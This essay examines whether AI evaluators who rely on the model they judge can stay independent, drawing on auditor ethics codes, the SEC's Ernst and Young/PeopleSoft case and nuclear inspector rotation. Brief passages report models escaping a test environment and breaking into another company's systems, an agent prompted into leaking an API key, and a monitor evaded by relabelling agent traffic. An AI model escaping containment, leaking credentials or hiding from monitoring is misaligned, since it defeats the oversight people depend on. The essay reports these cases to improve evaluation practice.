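# Keeping AI evaluators independent when they rely on the model they judge

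## What evaluator independence means and how using a model could weaken it

An AI evaluator is a person or organisation that judges an AI system's abilities, behaviour or safety. Some evaluators work for the company that built the system, others for nonprofits, consultancies or public bodies. Their findings can affect whether a company releases a model and whether outsiders believe what the company says about it. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading developers, committed to embedding independent evaluators in their laboratories with privileges similar to an employee's, as Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues describe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026).

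Suppose an evaluator asks the model she is testing to write her test scripts, summarise several hundred pages of logs and tidy her draft report. At the end of the month, she has to say whether that model is safe enough to release. She may have no financial ties to the developer, so checking who pays her would not settle whether working with the model all day biases her verdict. If it does, how much distance should oversight put between the people who use a model and the people who judge it?

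Evaluators employed by a developer face the problem most directly because of dogfooding, a company's use of its own product in daily work, partly to test it. According to Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, developers increasingly use their most capable models for safety-critical tasks and to automate parts of their own research. A staff evaluator who refused to use the model would be working differently from most of her colleagues. An outside evaluator who uses the model is not dogfooding, but she can form the same habits.

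### Independence as auditors define it

Financial auditors distinguish two kinds of independence, which the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) defines in its *Handbook of the International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants* (2025). Independence of mind means being able to reach and report a judgement without being influenced by one's own interests or ties. Independence in appearance means having no ties that would lead an informed outsider to doubt the judgement. This outsider weighs every relevant fact that the accountant knows or could reasonably be expected to know.

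The code requires independence both of mind and in appearance because nobody can inspect a state of mind. IESBA explains in a short guide that independence of mind "is not enough", since an impartial observer also has to see the auditor as independent. An evaluator with a relative on the developer's board may judge fairly and still not appear independent. By contrast, daily use of a model is so common that an observer may not think of it as a tie, and any harm it does is to the evaluator's judgement.

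The code sorts the dangers to independence into five threats:

- **Self-interest:** a financial or other interest improperly influences the accountant's judgement or behaviour.
- **Self-review:** the accountant fails to evaluate properly some earlier work, done by herself or her own firm, on which she now relies.
- **Advocacy:** the accountant promotes a client's position so far that her objectivity suffers.
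- **Familiarity:** a long or close relationship makes the accountant too sympathetic to the client's interests or too accepting of its work.
- **Intimidation:** real or perceived pressure deters the accountant from acting objectively.

Heavy use of a model most obviously raises the familiarity and self-interest threats. It also raises the self-review threat when the evaluator built her tests with the model's help. The code defines objectivity partly as judgement free of "undue reliance" on technology. One of the biases it warns of is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid's output, or to take its silence as a sign that nothing is wrong, instead of checking.

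The accountants' code supplies good names for the threats, but it was not written for a reviewer who relies on the tool she is reviewing. An accountant who relies too heavily on software is normally using it to audit somebody's accounts. If an AI evaluator overrates the model as an assistant, she has already made a mistake about the subject of her report.

### Three forms of dependence

The imagined evaluator depends on the model through personal use. She writes, codes and analyses with it, including on tasks unrelated to the evaluation, and her dependence comes from her habits and skills. Disclosure rules cover shares and income more easily than habits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that *AEF-1*, an early standard for AI evaluations, requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. *Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes barring lead auditors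 from holding direct equity in the company they audit. An evaluator could meet both requirements and still be unable to do her daily work without the model.

An evaluator may also delegate part of the evaluation to a model, such as writing test questions, scoring answers or reading transcripts. Even if she is impartial, the model's errors can then pass into her findings. Evaluators are pushed to delegate when there is too much material to analyse themselves. In the summer of 2026 two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how internal models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The incident was so large that the investigators handed substantial analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents", in the words of Charnock and colleagues. They could not query the model involved in the incident, so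 the agents presumably did not run on it. Delegating to the model being judged would add the risk that it shares the blind spot the evaluator is looking for.

An evaluator's employer may also be the developer's customer or business partner. Accenture, for example, is building an evaluation practice with Anthropic, and BNN Bloomberg's *Accenture, Anthropic strike multi-year partnership to boost AI adoption* (2025) reported that tens of thousands of Accenture's own developers were due to use Anthropic's coding tool. An evaluator in such a firm might never use the model herself and still know that a harsh finding would be awkward for her superiors. Under IESBA's code for accountants, licensing technology from an audit client does not usually threaten independence if the deal is in the normal course of business and at arm's length. But a purchase can be of such a nature and size that it creates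 a self-interest threat, and the firm may then need to shrink the deal or take the person concerned off the audit.

One organisation can combine several of these. METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents, accepts no funding from AI companies, but it does use "significant free tokens" from them (tokens are the units developers use to measure model use). METR says it uses these for evaluations, research and engineering. Testing a model requires tokens, but using them for everyday engineering is a choice, and METR could come to depend on them for that work. METR publishes the arrangement and has a conflict-of-interest policy, which helps with independence in appearance, but disclosure cannot show whether the arrangement affects independence of mind.

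### Three suspected routes to bias

Using a model might bias an evaluator's judgement of it, mainly through familiarity, poorly calibrated trust and sunk reliance. A security incident described by METR (2026) illustrates all three, although it involved no verdict on any model.

In March 2026 a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, behind a login page. The researcher had "vibe-coded" the application, largely by prompting an AI model, and it contained a flaw that silently switched the login off. An attacker found the exposed site, prompted an agent to reveal the key that gave METR access to publicly available models, and ran up usage on it for three weeks.

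Familiarity helps to explain why nobody noticed the stolen usage for so long. METR runs very large evaluations, often on unreleased models, and its staff were "very acclimated" to strange error messages, many of which meant nothing. The stolen usage produced more of these messages, which staff had reasonably learned to ignore. An internal dashboard also did not show everyone the relevant data, and the key had no spending limit. Familiarity could affect an evaluation in the same way. Someone who has watched a model invent a file name fifty times may stop recording it as a fault. This is a little different from the auditors' familiarity threat, which is mostly about growing too sympathetic.

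Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in a system matches its reliability on the task. The METR application shows how trust can exceed reliability, because the program kept working while its protection was off. A user who judges code by whether it runs would not notice such a failure. METR does not report how carefully the researcher had checked the code, so the incident is weak evidence that anyone trusted it too much. Controlled evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as experiments on pilots and doctors who use automated aids. Evaluators can also trust a model too little, and those who do will waste time on false alarms.

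Sunk reliance is the work habits, skills and money an evaluator has already committed to a system, which give the evaluator something to lose by finding against it. The thief used credits worth about $600,000, which the developer had given to METR free of charge. That sum reflects the thief's use rather than METR's, but it gives an idea of how much an evaluator can draw from a developer without paying. An organisation that plans its research around free credits could lose them if its relations with the developer sour. An individual who concludes that a model is unfit for sensitive work may have to stop using it for her own. The example illustrates this incentive, but nothing in the incident suggests that METR softened a finding because of it.

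Kalkar and colleagues argue that financial ties, institutional incentives and ideological commitments can shape what experts notice, which evidence they pursue and how they present results, even without conscious intent. They point out that forensic science had to develop safeguards for this reason. They also note that the pool of qualified AI evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' own staff, and that the two groups often share social circles and ways of thinking about risk. This complicates any attempt to isolate the effect of using a model, because a heavy user who judges it leniently may be influenced by using it or by her social ties.

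### Finding a fault and reporting it

To see what these routes would do to an evaluation, it helps to borrow a definition from the economics of auditing. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined the quality of an audit as the probability, as the market assesses it, that an auditor will both discover a breach in a client's accounting system and report it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, count this among the two most cited definitions in the field. Applied to AI evaluation, and leaving the market's view aside, it becomes a product:

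quality = chance of finding a fault × chance of reporting it once found

The literature review *External Audit Quality* links the definition to two qualities of the auditor, competence and independence. Roughly, competence determines whether the auditor finds a problem, and independence determines whether they report it. Using a model can affect both. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic.

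| Evaluator (invented figures) | Chance of finding a fault | Chance of reporting it once found | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider who has never used the model | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| Heavy user of the model | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.42 |

Out of 100 faults, the outsider finds 40 and reports 38, while the heavy user finds 70 and reports 42. On these figures the heavy user gives the better evaluation, even though she is less independent and doesn't report 28 of the faults she finds, compared with 2 for the outsider.

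The heavy user loses her lead if she reports less than about 54 per cent of what she finds, since 0.38 divided by 0.70 is about 0.54. Using the model doesn't always raise the chance of finding a problem, either. The METR staff who had learned to ignore odd errors were worse placed to spot that particular problem than a nervous newcomer might have been. If habit and misplaced trust cut the heavy user's chance of finding a problem to 0.50, her result drops to 0.30 even if she is just as willing to report. But if her chance stays at 0.70 and she hands everything she finds to a colleague who is as free to report as the outsider, the pair reach 0.70 × 0.95, or about 0.67, which neither could manage alone.

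The net effect of using a model could be positive or negative, and we can find out which only by measuring it. One way would be to plant known faults and count how many each kind of evaluator finds and how many reach the report. Kalkar and colleagues propose similar proficiency tests for evaluators, modelled on those for forensic laboratories and, where feasible, mixed into routine work so that evaluators cannot tell which cases are simulated. Such a test would have to record what evaluators noticed as well as what they wrote, to distinguish failures to find faults from failures to report them. It should also count false alarms, which the formula leaves out, and give more weight to dangerous faults than to trivial ones.

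There is a serious argument that evaluators who use a model are more likely to find its failures. Someone who has never worked with a system may not know where to look. A model that behaves well in a short test may fail in the third hour of a long task, or only when a user phrases a request carelessly, as real users do. A person who works with it daily will run into such failures without trying. Auditors accept a version of this argument. IESBA calls an understanding of the client "fundamental to audit quality" in the same paragraph that warns of the familiarity threat.

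In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that METR judged some of the weaknesses it found would have been "highly non-obvious" without specific technical knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. One of them was very easy to exploit. The monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic and hid it from the monitoring. An outsider sending questions to the finished model would have had little chance of finding this weakness.

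The METR employee, however, had inside access to the system and spent three weeks deliberately attacking it, which is different from relying on a model for years to get work done. The example is therefore a better argument for closeness to the system than for dependence on it. If evaluators can learn a model's weak points in a few weeks of hard, purposeful use, they can get that closeness without coming to rely on the model. But if the revealing failures appear only to people who trust it with their real work, evaluators will have to depend on it somewhat to find them.

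## An auditor that used and sold its client's software: Ernst and Young and PeopleSoft

Financial auditors can also depend on the companies they judge, since they need bank accounts, telephones and software like anyone else. US rules let an auditor be an ordinary customer of a company it audits, but not its business partner. A case against Ernst and Young, one of the largest accounting firms, was about whether it had become a client's business partner. From 1994 to 1999 the firm audited PeopleSoft, a Californian company whose software helped large employers run payroll, personnel records and accounts. During those years Ernst and Young also used PeopleSoft's software, installed it for other companies and built a product on it.

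The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies and their auditors, charged Ernst & Young with lacking independence. After hearing eleven days of evidence, the SEC's chief administrative law judge, Brenda Murray, ruled against the firm (*In the Matter of Ernst & Young LLP*, 2004).

### Four relationships with one client

In 1996 PeopleSoft listed four relationships that it had with Ernst and Young. Only two of them were at issue in the case.

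| Ernst and Young's role | Money involved | The judge's view |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor of PeopleSoft's accounts | Earned almost $1.7 million, 1994–1999 | The role that required independence |
| Customer, using PeopleSoft's payroll and finance software internally | Not given | Not at issue |
| Licensee, building its own product with PeopleSoft's tools | Paid $375,000 in royalties and support fees; earned $767,500 | A joint product, and a violation |
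| Installer of PeopleSoft's software for other companies | Earned about $425 million, 1995–1999 | Permissible in itself, but a violation because of the joint selling |

The licensed product grew out of EY/GEMS, a program that Ernst and Young's tax practice had written to manage employees posted abroad and work out their taxes. In 1994 the firm licensed PeopleSoft's programming tools to build a version that ran inside PeopleSoft's personnel software. PeopleSoft had a say over the product's price and quality, and would receive 15 per cent of each licence fee and 30 per cent of each renewal fee, with a guaranteed minimum of $300,000. Ernst and Young licensed only three copies of the product.

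Ernst and Young earned roughly 250 times as much from installing PeopleSoft's software as from auditing PeopleSoft. Installation could cost a customer two to five times as much as the software, and by 1998 Ernst and Young had 400 consultants and 20 partners doing this work in the United States. PeopleSoft's customers, not PeopleSoft, paid for the installations, but every new PeopleSoft customer was a possible customer for Ernst and Young.

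The two companies therefore helped each other sell. Their sales staff swapped leads and confidential customer lists, and PeopleSoft's records show Ernst and Young involved in about 59 of its sales between the third quarters of 1997 and 1998. In December 1998 the firm's PeopleSoft consultants held a two-day planning meeting, with a PeopleSoft manager as the only outsider. They discussed "leveraging" the audit relationship, and the meeting papers described the two companies as "joined at the hip". The following July, an Ernst and Young project manager drafted a letter recommending the firm to Standard Register. A PeopleSoft vice president sent the letter, and Standard Register later paid Ernst and Young $11.6 million.

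Ernst and Young promoted PeopleSoft in return. Nobody had challenged the firm's internal use of the software, but for more than a year PeopleSoft's marketing used it to present the firm as a satisfied customer. One of the firm's staff also spoke at PeopleSoft's sales events. The firm expected these appearances to help it sell its own consulting.

### The test for a mutual interest

At the time, the SEC's guidance barred an auditor from any direct business relationship with a client, and from any indirect one large enough to matter, unless the auditor was acting "as a consumer in the normal course of business". The SEC reasoned that such a relationship could create a "mutuality or identity of interests", making the auditor's success depend partly on the client. The judge had to decide whether a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would expect the auditor to be impartial.

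The EY/GEMS licence failed this test because both companies earned more when the product sold well. PeopleSoft also provided technical help, approved the marketing materials and let Ernst and Young use its trademark. It did not matter that the sums were small. In 1989 three accounting firms had asked the SEC to allow joint work with clients if the work fell below a size threshold, and the SEC refused because it considered the closeness of the relationship a problem as well as the revenue.

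Ernst and Young replied that it was only a consumer of programming tools. The SEC had created the consumer exception because the original rule, read strictly, would have barred the auditor of the A&P grocery chain from buying a loaf of bread there. The judge held that Ernst and Young was not a consumer in this sense, because it had passed PeopleSoft's tools on to customers inside a new product. The deal was also unusual. Edmund Coulson, the partner in charge of independence and a former chief accountant of the SEC, knew of no other case in which the firm had paid a royalty to an audit client. He had approved the licence without reading it, after two or three phone calls of about twenty minutes each.

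The installation business was harder to decide. The judge accepted that the firm was a consumer in the normal course of business when it took the licence it needed to install PeopleSoft's software. The SEC had also said in 1989 that an auditor and its client could generally serve the same customer under separate contracts. But the judge found that the shared leads, joint sales efforts and mutual endorsements went "too far", and that together they gave the two companies a common interest, so the firm lost its independence.

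Ernst and Young's software expert argued that anyone with a modest understanding of the industry would know that "partner" and "alliance" were routine marketing terms. The judge answered that independence rules protect the reasonable investor, not a specialised group, and that an auditor must meet a stricter standard than its competitors in consulting. Staff at AI companies and evaluation firms could make the same argument about a developer's partner programme, but it would be just as poor an answer to members of the public who rely on the evaluation.

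### A violation without a bad audit

The charges the SEC (2002) announced concerned joint business relationships, not mistakes in PeopleSoft's accounts. This was important to Ernst and Young's defence. The firm argued that investors had suffered no harm, and that earlier cases in which the SEC had considered suspending a firm involved serious audit failures. It also said that the rules were too vague to follow, that other installers had closer ties to PeopleSoft, and that no investor or analyst had complained. According to *Auditor Draws Six-Month New-Client Ban* (2004), it described itself as merely a PeopleSoft customer.

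The judge rejected the complaint that the guidance was vague, partly because the firm had promised to follow the same guidance when it settled an earlier independence case in 1995. Investors had not spoken up, but most of the evidence consisted of internal documents and emails they could not have seen.

The SEC did not have to prove that the audits were wrong, because an audit must give investors a reason to believe a company's accounts as well as be accurate. In an earlier case against KPMG, the SEC had held that even a properly performed audit does not establish that the auditor was independent. A rule that required proof of an error would also usually apply only after the damage was done, if at all, because outsiders can seldom check an audit without repeating much of it.

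William Mooney, a former audit partner who testified for the firm, had previously called appearance an "arbitrary and capricious" standard for independence because it leaves open whose perception counts. At the hearing he agreed that independence in appearance is important for investors' confidence. The observer in the test is assumed to be reasonable and to know the facts, which partly answers his objection, but reasonable people can still disagree about what that observer would think.

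The SEC did not need to prove bias, so the case is poor evidence that business ties distort auditors' judgement. The lead audit partner, Richard Frick, did not learn about the royalties until April 1999, when most of the audits were finished, so they could not have swayed him in those. But he did know about the installation business. Ernst and Young's partners shared in the pooled revenue of its audit, tax and consulting practices, and the firm assessed each partner partly on sales. Frick therefore had a financial reason to keep PeopleSoft happy, whether or not it affected his work.

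The firm did not appeal, and the penalties took effect ten days after the decision, under the SEC's *Order Granting Motion for Expedited Entry of Final Order* (2004). For six months Ernst and Young could not take on new audit clients registered with the SEC. It also had to repay its $1,686,500 in audit fees, plus $478,050 in interest, and hire an outside consultant to work on its independence procedures and report to the SEC. Carlino's *E&Y won't challenge client ban* reported that the firm called the sanctions "harsh". But the order let the firm keep its consulting income, and the audit fees it repaid came to about 0.4 per cent of that income. The ban on new clients presumably cost the firm more.

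### Bias that an auditor may not notice

*Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), by Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, argues that most biased auditing is unconscious rather than corrupt. Accounting often leaves room for interpretation, and people tend to find a reading of the evidence more convincing when they would benefit from it. Frick could therefore have sincerely believed that PeopleSoft's importance to his firm never affected his judgement and still have been wrong.

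In one of their experiments, students read a file on a fictional company that was up for sale. Some played the buyer or the seller, and others played an auditor working for one side. The sellers' auditors publicly valued the company more highly than the buyers' auditors did, possibly because they were knowingly helping their clients. The researchers therefore also asked the auditors for a private estimate of the company's true value, and offered to reward them for coming close to the figure given by impartial experts. This gave any auditor who had knowingly skewed the public figure a reason to be honest in private. The sellers' auditors still gave private estimates about 30 per cent higher, on average, than those of the buyers' auditors.

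This suggests that the students believed their slanted valuations. They had no long relationship with their clients, so being assigned to one side seems to have been enough to bias them. If professional evaluators behave the same way, asking them to declare that they feel impartial will reveal little. However, the students had no professional licence to lose and no colleagues reviewing their work. They were also estimating a value, which is more open to interpretation than many of the facts an auditor checks.

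Ronald King's *An Experimental Investigation of Self-Serving Biases in an Auditing Trust Game* (2002) responded to an argument by Bazerman and colleagues that auditors cannot psychologically maintain their independence. In King's experiment, managers' unverifiable assurances led some participants playing auditors to trust the managers too much. Participants in groups that put social pressure on them to follow group norms did not show this bias. The result implies that the bias can occur but isn't inevitable, and that a profession with strong norms may be able to correct it.

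For AI evaluators, this would depend on the group's norms. Colleagues who expect every claim about a model to be checked could restrain a lenient evaluator. But if everyone in the group relies on the same model and shares her view of its quirks, they could instead reinforce her leniency. Neither experiment tested people judging a tool they used themselves.

### The present rule on buying from a client

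The current rule, Rule 2-01 of Regulation S-X (in the SEC's *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*), treats an auditor as lacking independence if the auditor cannot judge objectively and impartially, or if a reasonable investor who knew the relevant facts would conclude that. It bars the accounting firm, and the staff the rule covers, from having any "direct or material indirect business relationship" with an audit client. The exception now covers an auditor who "is a consumer in the ordinary course of business".

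The rule does not define an ordinary consumer. The judge in the PeopleSoft case quoted an explanation the SEC gave in 2000, when it proposed amending its independence rules. The SEC said an auditor is generally a consumer when buying routine products on the same terms as other customers, but not when reselling them. It added that a purchase is not in the ordinary course of business if it is "significant to the firm or its employees". This condition could matter a lot for AI evaluators, because a tool they use for most of their work is significant to them even if it costs $20 a month.

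An auditor covered by the rule generally cannot borrow from a client, except for loans such as a car loan secured on the car. She may also have a mortgage from a client on her main home if she took it out before the rule covered her. She may hold a client's credit card if she keeps her outstanding balance on cards and other consumer loans from that client at $10,000 or less, allowing for the payment date and any grace period. Amendments summarised by the Center for Audit Quality (2021) added exceptions for some student loans and small consumer loans. Her savings at a client bank generally cannot exceed the deposit insurance limit.

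These limits restrict what the auditor has at stake rather than how often she uses the service. She can buy lunch every day with a credit card issued by the client, provided she does not build up a large debt. She can keep her savings at a bank she audits as long as she would get them back if the bank failed.

Later SEC guidance is less specific about buying a client's software. *Application of the Commission's Rules on Auditor Independence*, which the SEC's staff updated in 2019, repeats the 1989 warning about profit-sharing ventures in its answer on business relationships, but that answer does not cover software bought from a client. Other answers cover sales to clients. An accounting firm may sell a client tax-preparation software if the client's audit committee approves, but not a module that generates tax figures for the client's accounts, which the firm would then have to audit. The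 international accountants' code does cover licensing technology from a client.

### Two evaluators and one model

The line in the PeopleSoft case ran roughly between paying for the software and profiting from its sales. A customer who pays a fixed price gains nothing when the seller signs up somebody else, but a partner does gain, even if the money comes from a third party. The SEC's *Final Rule*, which revised the independence rules in 2000, illustrates a shared interest with a $200,000 audit fee, half of it payable only if the client successfully sells shares to the public within a year.

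Rule 2-01 does not apply to AI evaluators, but we can consider what it would imply for two invented ones. Maria works for a consultancy that builds customer-service systems on a developer's model and sells them to banks. The developer recommends the consultancy to its own customers. The consultancy also evaluates the model for safety. Maria leads that work and never uses the model for anything else. If she finds that it leaks customers' data, her employer will probably lose sales.

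Maria would fail the test, for much the same reasons as Ernst and Young. Separate contracts with the banks would not help if the consultancy and the developer sold the systems together. Poor sales would not be much of a defence either. The consultancy might propose a firewall between Maria's team and its sales staff. The SEC considered firewalls for accounting firms in 2000 and found them unworkable, because auditing standards sometimes require auditors to talk to the client's consultants. This objection might not apply to AI evaluation, but a firewall would leave Maria's employer with the same interest in the result. That interest would be weaker if the consultancy built on several developers' models and could move its customers from one to another.

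Anna works for a nonprofit that sells nothing connected with AI models. She subscribes to the model she evaluates at the standard price and terms, and uses it all day to write and code. She earns no more if the developer does well, so she looks like an ordinary consumer. That would change if the developer gave her large amounts of free use that other customers could not get, or if she appeared in its advertising as a satisfied user.

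But Anna differs from the grocer's auditor because her job is to judge the product she uses. An auditor who buys bread from A&P checks the company's accounts, so her opinion of the bread hardly matters. The consumer exception can show that Anna has no commercial stake in the model, but it was not designed to detect whether using a product has distorted her opinion of it.

The SEC's condition about significant purchases fits the problem better, because it would lead us to ask how much Anna's work would suffer if she cancelled her subscription. The limits on auditors' debts suggest one way to act on the answer. Her employer could let her use the model as much as she liked, provided that she could switch to another one without much disruption. She would then have less to lose from an unfavourable finding, though she could still grow used to the model's faults or trust it too much.

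## Inspectors who stay too long: rotation in nuclear plants, restaurants and audits

Someone who inspects the same place for years can grow used to its faults, or fond of the people who run it. Many regulators therefore limit how long an inspector may stay. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing inspectors inside nuclear power plants in 1978 and has since changed its limit five times. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the plan to embed evaluators in AI companies borrows from the NRC's use of resident inspectors.

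### An office inside the plant

Until the late 1970s, the NRC's inspectors travelled to plants from regional offices. They spent only about a quarter of their time on site, much of it reading records, according to *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation For Maintaining Objectivity Of Resident Inspectors*, a 1983 review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

Under its *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), the NRC's policy is to place two resident inspectors at a site with one or two reactors and three at a site with three. They watch work in progress and are usually the first to investigate when something goes wrong. They also inspect at night and at weekends, and try to keep the timing unpredictable.

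The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires the plant's operator to give residents "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to a regular employee's, once they have identified themselves and met the site's security and radiation controls. The operator also provides an office, and FindLaw's copy of the regulation suggests 250 square feet. The NRC brings its own furniture, supplies and communication equipment, so residents do not need the operator's equipment to write up their findings.

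The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* defines objectivity as freedom from both partiality and antagonism towards a company or its employees. The NRC has several rules to protect it:

- A resident may stay at one site for at most ten years, and a promotion there does not restart the clock. Only a senior official can approve a substantially longer stay.
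- She should not normally return to the same site, though a regional administrator may allow it after at least four years in other posts.
- She must spend at least one week a year inspecting somewhere else.
- Her manager should watch her work on site at least once a year, and must record her objectivity in her annual appraisal.
- She has to disclose any earlier relationships with plant staff, and the NRC (2022) discourages her from joining social activities that involve them.

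Managers also ask whether the inspector checks the company's information for herself and whether the facts support her findings. An older NRC manual, which GAO reprinted, told supervisors to look for patterns rather than single incidents. One warning sign was an inspector who reacted to NRC policy by protecting the company.

### How the limit went from three years to ten

Callan (1997), then the NRC's executive director for operations, traces the limit's early history in *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity*. In *Staff Requirements*, Safford (2025), the NRC's secretary, records the decision that includes the latest change.

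| Date | Longest normal stay at one site | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| By 1980 | 3 years | To keep inspectors objective |
| 1981 | 5 years | Trouble recruiting and keeping inspectors; no problem with objectivity so far |
| 1984 | No fixed limit | GAO's advice that forced moves would drive out experienced staff |
| 1988 | 5 years | Objectivity, a fresh look at each plant and a larger pool of experienced inspectors |
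| 1997–98 | 7 years | A budget saving, projected at $1.75 million |
| 2025 | 10 years | Continued difficulty in filling posts |

The NRC reintroduced a limit in 1988 partly to protect objectivity. Each time it relaxed the limit, it did so mainly to save money or keep staff. In *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, Hanson (2025) justified a vote for the ten-year limit by saying that posts that require people to move are hard to fill, and did not mention objectivity. The ten-year figure is therefore a poor guide to how long an inspector can stay before her judgement suffers.

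The NRC did have trouble keeping inspectors. In 1983 it estimated that an inspector would lose an average of $7,700 by moving. When it began sending regional inspectors to live near plants, 17 per cent of its reactor inspectors left in a year, compared with 3.5 per cent the year before. Most of those who left were regional inspectors who had been told to move or expected to be told. In the 1997 financial year, 39 residents left the programme, about 22 per cent of the total. By that November, residents had been at their current sites for an average of 1.4 years, so few can have been close to the five-year limit.

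### Official reviews of inspectors' objectivity

GAO reported in 1983 that the NRC had not found inspectors' loss of objectivity to be a significant problem, though it had only limited ways of testing for it. One inspector suspended for accepting free tickets from a utility employee worked from a regional office rather than at the plant. Canada had kept two inspectors at each nuclear plant for about 20 years without requiring them to rotate, and its regulator had identified no possible cases of lost objectivity.

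This is only weak evidence that long stays are harmless. Supervisors learn much of what they know about a plant from its resident inspector, so an inspector who has stopped noticing problems can look to them much like one whose plant has few problems. GAO recommended more checks on inspectors instead of forced moves. Some regional offices already changed an inspector's supervisor every three years, sent supervisors to the plant every month, or lent inspectors to other plants for about two weeks.

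Callan's paper was more favourable to rotation. It said the five-year limit had helped keep inspectors objective and given the NRC a fresh "set of eyes", but it based this on past experience and gave no figures comparing what new and long-serving inspectors found.

A recent complaint concerned an inspector who finished a tour at one plant, worked for several years on matters involving its operator, and then became a resident inspector at a neighbouring plant run by the same company. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) found that the rules were inconsistent, because one manual set a seven-year limit while another allowed repeated tours at the same site. It warned that this could create the appearance of a conflict of interest, though it did not find that the posting broke the rules.

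When the NRC adopted the ten-year limit, its staff concluded that existing safeguards would detect any loss of objectivity from longer stays, according to a report later that year by the NRC Office of the Inspector General. The commissioners ordered a follow-up study of recruitment and retention, not objectivity.

The NRC publishes a yearly measure called "Resident Inspector Objectivity through Diverse Experience", which turns red, the worst rating, when at least six inspectors miss their annual week at another site. It was red in 2025, which Aird (2026), in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025*, attributed to a government shutdown. The measure tracks whether inspectors follow a rule meant to protect their objectivity, but an inspector could follow that rule every year and still overlook more and more at her own plant.

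### New and returning inspectors in Florida's restaurants

A better test is to compare what new and returning inspectors find in the same place. Jin and Lee (2018) did this in *A Tale of Repetition*, using Florida restaurant inspections that an earlier version of the paper (Jin and Lee, 2014) dates to 2003–2010. They compared an inspector's second visit to a restaurant with the first visit of a replacement, and found that new inspectors reported 13 to 18 per cent more violations than returning inspectors did.

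Jin and Lee still found the gap after controlling for differences in inspectors' standards. One inspector may care most about fridge temperatures and another about hand-washing, so the second could find many problems in a restaurant that satisfied the first. Jin and Lee think the gap probably comes from inspectors paying more attention on a first visit.

Improvements at the restaurant would not explain the result either. The new inspector came after the returning one, so if the restaurant had been getting cleaner, she should have found fewer violations. However, a longer list of violations is not necessarily better, since a newcomer might record trivial faults that her predecessor had sensibly ignored.

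The comparison was with an inspector's second visit, so some of the attention had already been lost by then. A rotation limit of seven or ten years comes too late to prevent that loss and can only stop it from growing, if it does grow.

### Factory auditors who had been there before

Large brands often pay private auditors to check working conditions in their suppliers' factories. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers around the world in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*. Audit teams reported fewer violations when they had visited the supplier before, and also when the supplier, not the buyer, paid for the audit.

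This comparison is less clear-cut than the one in Florida. A returning team may report fewer violations because the factory has corrected its faults since the last audit, in which case the lower count is accurate. The team may also have become friendly with the managers, or be looking less carefully. These explanations call for different remedies, and a count of violations isn't enough to tell them apart.

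The study also found that more experienced and better-trained teams reported more violations. An auditor can therefore benefit from inspecting many factories but become less effective by returning to the same one. An AI evaluator might likewise learn more from testing ten models than from using one model for ten years, although the study does not show that.

### Changing the audit partner or the audit firm

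Regulators can require a company to change the partner who leads its audit, the audit firm, or both. In the United States, a lead partner must hand over a public company's audit after five years and stay off it for another five, but the company can keep the same firm indefinitely. The European Union also requires listed companies, banks and insurers to change firms. The normal limit is ten years, though member states may allow longer if the company puts the audit out to tender or hires two firms jointly.

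Several studies suggest that the first years with a new audit firm are the riskiest. Geiger and Raghunandan (2002), in *Auditor Tenure and Audit Reporting Failures*, looked at American companies that went bankrupt between 1996 and 1998. They found that auditors in their early years with a company were more likely to issue a last report before the bankruptcy without warning that the company might not survive.

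Carcello and Nagy (2004), in *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, compared companies cited for fraudulent accounts with companies that were not. Fraud was more likely in an audit firm's first three years with a client, and they found no evidence that it was more likely when the firm had audited the client for a long time.

These results count against changing firms often, but they are not conclusive, because most of the companies changed auditors without being required to. A company in trouble may fall out with its auditor, or the auditor may drop it as too risky, so new auditors may have worse clients. Under compulsory rotation, healthy companies would change firms too.

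The evidence for changing the partner is stronger. *Audit Partner Tenure and Audit Quality* (Carey and Simnett, 2006) studied Australian companies at a time when no rule limited how long a partner could stay with a client. Partners who had been with a client for more than seven years were less likely to warn that a struggling company might fail.

In *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (2014), Lennox, Wu and Zhang used unusual data from China to compare companies' accounts before and after the audit. Auditors made corrections more often in a new partner's first year and in the departing partner's last. Fresh eyes may explain the new partner's corrections but not the departing partner's. The departing partner was perhaps more careful because a colleague was about to see the work.

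A new partner has the firm's files and can question the staff who worked on the last audit, while a new firm starts with much less information. This may be why changing partners looks better than changing firms, although the studies covered different countries and measured failure differently.

### Fresh eyes and lost knowledge

Rotation can affect how likely an inspector is to find a fault and how likely she is to report it. A newcomer has no friendships to protect, so she may report more of what she finds. Whether she finds more faults is less certain, because she looks harder but knows less about where to look.

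Resident inspectors told GAO that they generally needed one to two years to feel comfortable at a plant. Some added that after a couple of years they began to see patterns in faults that had first seemed isolated, which led them to deeper problems. A newcomer might report each faulty valve without noticing that a maintenance policy was causing all the faults.

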